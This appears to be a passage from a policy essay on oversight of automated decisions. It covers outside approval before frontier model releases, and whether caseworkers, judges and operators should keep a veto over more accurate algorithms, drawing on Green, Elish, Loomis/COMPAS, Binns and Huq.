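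Companies also have a conflict of interest. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release work for the company that will earn money from it. Withholding a model can also serve a company's interests, by making the model seem unusually powerful or by reserving it for favoured customers. Outsiders usually can't see enough of the evidence to tell whether a decision was based on safety.

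Amodei also proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and limit the speed of development. In June, he had already compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that unsafe models should not stay on the market.

Wrongly releasing a model is harder to reverse than wrongly withholding it. A developer that withholds a model can release it later, although people may lose valuable uses in the meantime. After a release, the developer can withdraw access, unless it has published the model for anyone to download, but it can't undo an attack that someone has already carried out with the model. Companies should therefore be free to withhold a model on their own judgment, but for the most dangerous models, an outside authority should also have to agree before release. That authority would need to understand the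 model nearly as well as its developer does. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could help supply that knowledge.

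## Is a human veto worth keeping when the system decides better?

Suppose a benefits office has a system that makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers. The case for taking away the caseworkers' power to veto its decisions has three premises:

1. The system is more accurate than the people who oversee it.
2. Accuracy falls when those people can override it.
3. The decision matters only for its outcome.

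If all three are true, the veto leaves people worse off on average and the office should abolish it.

Rejecting a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes a highly effective machine-learning tool that Flint, Michigan, used to find defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment, which found defective pipes far less often. Anyone could check the tool's predictions by digging, and determining what a pipe is made of doesn't require a hearing. Most decisions about people are harder to check, and accuracy is not all that matters in them.

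### Accurate at what?

A system's measured accuracy is how often its outputs match the record someone chose as the right answer. Usually the provider or the deployer chooses the record and does the measuring, and both have reasons to hope for a good result. Epic's sepsis tool did much worse in an outside test than the company had reported.

Even an accurate count of mistakes can lead an office to the wrong choice, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose that in 1,000 benefit decisions the system makes 40 mistakes, of which 35 are wrong refusals and 5 are wrong payments. Staff make 60 mistakes, of which 10 are wrong refusals and 50 are wrong payments. If a wrong refusal does four times as much harm as a wrong payment, the system's mistakes do 145 units of harm and the staff's do 90. A veto is one remedy, but the office could also set the system to refuse people less readily.

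Solove and Matsumi (2024) have a more basic objection to what they call the "Awful Human Argument", the claim that people often decide badly and machines can do better. They argue that algorithms change the nature of a decision about a person. Reaching a just sentence is a different task from forecasting reoffending, so a tool's accuracy at forecasting can't show that it sentences better than a judge.

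Whether the second premise is true depends on the staff and the system. Most bail judges in one large American city did worse than the algorithm they could override, while child-protection teams seem to have used their power to override well. An office whose staff overturn too many correct outputs could keep the veto but limit it to cases where staff know a relevant fact that the system lacks.

As systems improve, the first premise will be true of more decisions, and the second probably will be too, because there will be fewer errors to catch. Better performance does not affect whether the third is true.

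### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green largely accepts the second premise but does not conclude that machines should decide everything. Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned controversial American risk tools used in criminal justice and child protection. He found three approaches:

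| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | The GDPR | An agency can escape the rule by adding a token human step |
| Leave room for human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People tend to follow wrong advice and reject right advice |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and the usual aids, such as explanations, often fail |

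Green first argues that little evidence supports these policies. London police officers, for example, believed matches from a live facial recognition system about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Green also thinks it is unreasonable for an agency to buy a system because it predicts better than the staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

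The second flaw is that human oversight makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame when it fails. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green adds that even perfect oversight would not justify a system whose purpose is unjust, and would only make the system harder to oppose.

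Field results published since 2022 support part of this. The bail judges did about as badly as Green would expect, but the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, imposed less needless cash bail than the tool would have, and the child-protection teams had callers' accounts that their model lacked. Much of Green's evidence comes from experiments, where participants usually have only the facts on the screen. His claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is therefore too broad, but he is right that an agency shouldn't assume they can. The second flaw is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected if it couldn't have promised human review.

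Green's alternative is what he calls institutional oversight, and it has two stages. An agency must first justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be off limits however well they worked. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm:

- If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
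- If it needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should decide mostly or entirely by itself.
- In other cases people should decide alone unless careful research shows that the algorithm helps them.

An agency that planned to combine human judgment with an algorithm would have to test the combination beforehand, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring it afterwards. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar process for surveillance technology since 2018, with a public meeting and a city council vote.

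Green therefore agrees with the case against the veto for one class of decisions, and warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. His proposal would also put responsibility on the people who choose the system. Its weakness is that, by default, people would decide alone until research is complete. This protects the public from bad algorithms but not from bad officials, and the research could take years. Public approval doesn't guarantee good judgment either, as residents saw in Flint.

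### The person nearest the accident

A veto is supposed to ensure that someone answers for each decision, but that person can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology.

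In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking down. The police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

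Elish found a similar pattern after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators, and managers had tolerated a recurring pipe fault for weeks, but the press blamed human error.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the technicians could not have known, and partly because the accidents had been investigated for months before they became widely known. A few famous accidents can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly, but they suggest that this is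 most likely when an accident makes the news before anyone has investigated it.

More recent papers predict the same in other fields. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends medicines that a patient should not take, and the blame falls on the nurse whose job has become checking its advice. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), one reason is that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue.

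Operators are sometimes responsible for the errors they miss. The Uber driver, for example, could have watched the road. But it is fair to hold an operator responsible for missing an error only if they had the relevant facts, training, time, authority and a workable alternative, all of which any usable override requires. Their employer also must not have given them a conflicting job, such as clearing 60 files an hour.

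That last condition reflects the question in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* of whether an operator's role is too demanding or involves conflicting duties. Understanding the situation isn't enough, because an operator may still feel like a cog in a machine they can't affect, as *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) points out about military teams that use AI.

After a failure, someone has to establish whether these conditions were met. Most systems record that a person clicked "approve". *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) recommends logs that also record what the operator could see when approving. If a caseworker confirms a wrong refusal and the log shows that the applicant's payslip was never on the screen and the next case opened 40 seconds later, the office would have to explain its software and its targets. If the log shows that the payslip was on the screen for ten minutes, it would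 be reasonable to ask the caseworker what happened.

Accountability is therefore a poor reason to give operators a veto they can't use well, because such a veto mainly provides someone to blame. It is better for a named official who chose the system and can withdraw it to answer for its errors. Operators who do have a veto should answer for how they use it, but the official remains responsible for every error the operators could not have caught.

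### Loomis and the judge's discretion

A Wisconsin case shows how a court can use human discretion to justify a tool it doubts. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He scored high on all three scales of COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. The judge cited that rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

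Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the score's accuracy because its maker treated the method as a trade secret, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool should not take gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices said he could check the answers that went into the score, and they expected judges to use discretion in deciding what the score meant for each defendant.

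The court ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must carry written warnings, including that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that some studies questioned whether it disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk. A concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* stressed that a court may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

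Green thinks this reasoning is circular. The justices upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge said it would have been the same without the score. But there is no reason to show a judge a score that cannot change the sentence, and if it can, the judge's discretion does not make the score more accurate.

The court's list of permitted uses partly answers him, since a score can help a judge set the terms of supervision, such as drug tests or electronic monitoring. But the list also includes diverting low-risk offenders from prison, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that scores may not determine whether someone goes there. The two would be consistent if scores could only keep people out of prison. The court did not say that, and in Loomis's case the score had counted against him.

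Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, is more sympathetic and sees an attempt to fit a bureaucratic tool to the moral judgment that sentencing requires. That seems a fair account of what the court wanted, but the warnings are an inadequate way to achieve it. To override COMPAS well, a judge needs to know when it is wrong about a particular defendant. Because the same warnings appear in every report, they only give the judge reasons to distrust COMPAS in general.

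### "Humanwashing"

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare loose talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are, in *Humanwashing*. They argue that the phrase suits remote-controlled machines because sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back. A decision about a loan or a benefit has no such return path. Being "in the loop" can then mean only that someone keeps you informed, as it does among colleagues.

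They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If no effect is evident, the claim is probably humanwashing. These are good questions for a supplier, but a careful reviewer of a good system may also have no visible effect until someone plants an error.

Wilson and colleagues also suggest that better models may lead to worse outcomes, because experiments have found that adding people to an AI system that outperforms them tends to reduce its accuracy. That doesn't follow from the experiments. Suppose people are right 80% of the time, a system 70%, and the two together 84%. A new version is right 92% of the time alone and 88% with people. Adding people now lowers accuracy by four percentage points, but their joint decisions are still more accurate than before the upgrade.

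Oversight that works at first can also turn into humanwashing. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who received direct answers from an AI system relied on it more over time and were less able to detect even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance. An office that tested its reviewers in the first month should therefore test them again after a year.

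### Reasons that do not depend on average accuracy

The third premise was that a decision matters only for its outcome. People have other reasons for wanting a person involved, and some are also reasons to doubt that an average describes the outcome well. They support different powers:

| Reason | Power it supports |
|---|---|
| Each person deserves judgment on their own case | A human decision in each case, where the law calls for moral or contextual judgment |
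| People should be able to give and hear reasons | A hearing beforehand if the harm is irreversible, otherwise an appeal |
| A system can repeat one error in every case | Audit, and the power to suspend the system |
| Society may want to change course | The power to withdraw the system, with a fallback |

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) discusses individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this idea. Suppose a benefits office can accept late claims for "good cause", and a man applies three weeks late because he was sitting with a dying neighbour. A model's training data may contain no claim with a similar reason, but an official can consider what the deadline is for and whether it would be decent to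 enforce it.

Officials generalise too, and another official might turn away someone with the same excuse. A language model can also read the man's letter and consider a new reason. Binns's claim therefore now depends less on what software can take into account and more on whether a machine's conclusion can count as a judgment that someone is accountable for. If he is right, a veto is not really enough, because the official should be judging the case and not just checking a recommendation. The argument does not apply to legal questions that need no judgment, such as whether a claimant has reached pension age.

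**Giving and hearing reasons.** AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) reports that Nevada planned to use generative AI in appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling with its own analysis, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

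A referee with a veto in every case may still not hear anyone's side. Five minutes is enough to read a recommendation, but hardly enough to read the transcript and evidence as well. The referee would only have to sign the document to agree with it, but would have to rewrite it to disagree, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. The claimant would receive written reasons signed by someone who might be unable to explain them.

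An appeal can work better if it is quick and the official who hears it starts afresh and can change the result. Such an appeal is probably enough when the decision is about a small advance payment. It isn't enough when the decision is to deport someone or take a child into care, because winning months later can't undo the harm. In those cases, a person who can change the decision should hear objections before it takes effect.

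Caseworkers tend to make different mistakes, whereas a system repeats the same mistake wherever the same facts arise. Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a month. Staff get 600 wrong and the system normally gets 300 wrong, but once in five years a faulty update makes it get 4,000 wrong in a single month. Over the five years the system still makes fewer mistakes, 21,700 compared with 36,000, so the danger of a bad month is no reason to go back to staff permanently.

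It is a reason to find the fault quickly. If the office notices after one week of a four-week month and has staff decide the remaining claims, it makes about 1,450 mistakes that month instead of 4,000. Individual vetoes reveal the fault slowly, since each caseworker sees only a few of the affected claims. They help more if someone counts them every day and has the authority to suspend the system when the number rises sharply. Staff can all make the same error too, for instance if the office manual misstates the law, so the same audit should cover their decisions.

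A government might decide to measure need differently, or conclude that it should never have scored claimants. It can act on either decision only if someone can switch the system off and staff still know how to do the work. This is a reason to keep the power to withdraw a system and to pay for a fallback. It doesn't require a human veto in every case, but some staff should regularly decide cases without the system, to keep their skills and give the office decisions to compare with the system's.

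### Should there be a right to a human decision?

Many governments have endorsed a right to a human decision, at least in ethics guidelines. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. Shany (2023) considers whether the justifications offered for the right match those that helped earlier human rights gain recognition. This comparison can help predict whether the right will gain recognition in international law, but it doesn't settle whether people would be better off with it.

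Huq thinks there should be no general right to a human decision. He considers four grounds for one and finds that none justifies it: that human decisions are more accurate overall, that people should be able to take part and give their reasons, that machines don't give reasoned or individual consideration, and that automation harms society more widely, for example by shifting power. He thinks people should instead have a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would include due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees that the aim should be better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them.

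Huq also argues that officials should not use a machine if there is nothing suitable for it to predict, such as when no measure captures good performance in a job, or if the decision involves moral judgment. The limit on moral judgment covers much of what Binns wants to protect, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

The weakness in Huq's alternative is that calibration describes a group. If a system gives 100 people a 30% risk and 30 of them reoffend, it is well calibrated for that group, but the score doesn't show which of them will reoffend. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake. A right to good calibration would not have helped Taylor much, because a well-calibrated system can still be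 wrong about one person. She needed someone who would look at her file and could correct it. An appeal can provide that without a human veto in every case.

Leaving a better system unused also harms people, but they are much harder to find. A family in Flint whose lead pipe stayed in the ground for another year may not know that the old tool would have sent a crew to their house. Suppose the benefits office's system would make 300 mistakes a month by itself, and staff vetoes raise that to 450. Nobody can identify the 150 extra people harmed by the veto. By contrast, someone the system wrongly refuses has a letter to show a journalist. Officials who fear bad publicity will therefore tend to keep a veto even when it does more harm than good.

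Appeals can correct some of the mistakes that remain without the veto. If 200 of the 300 mistakes are wrong refusals, half of the people wrongly refused appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed, the number of mistakes falls to 220. The people who don't appeal still get nothing, and they are likely to include people who are ill, can't read the letter or have no address to receive it. An office that removes the general veto should therefore still have someone phone applicants in these situations, and let the caller overturn a refusal before it takes effect.
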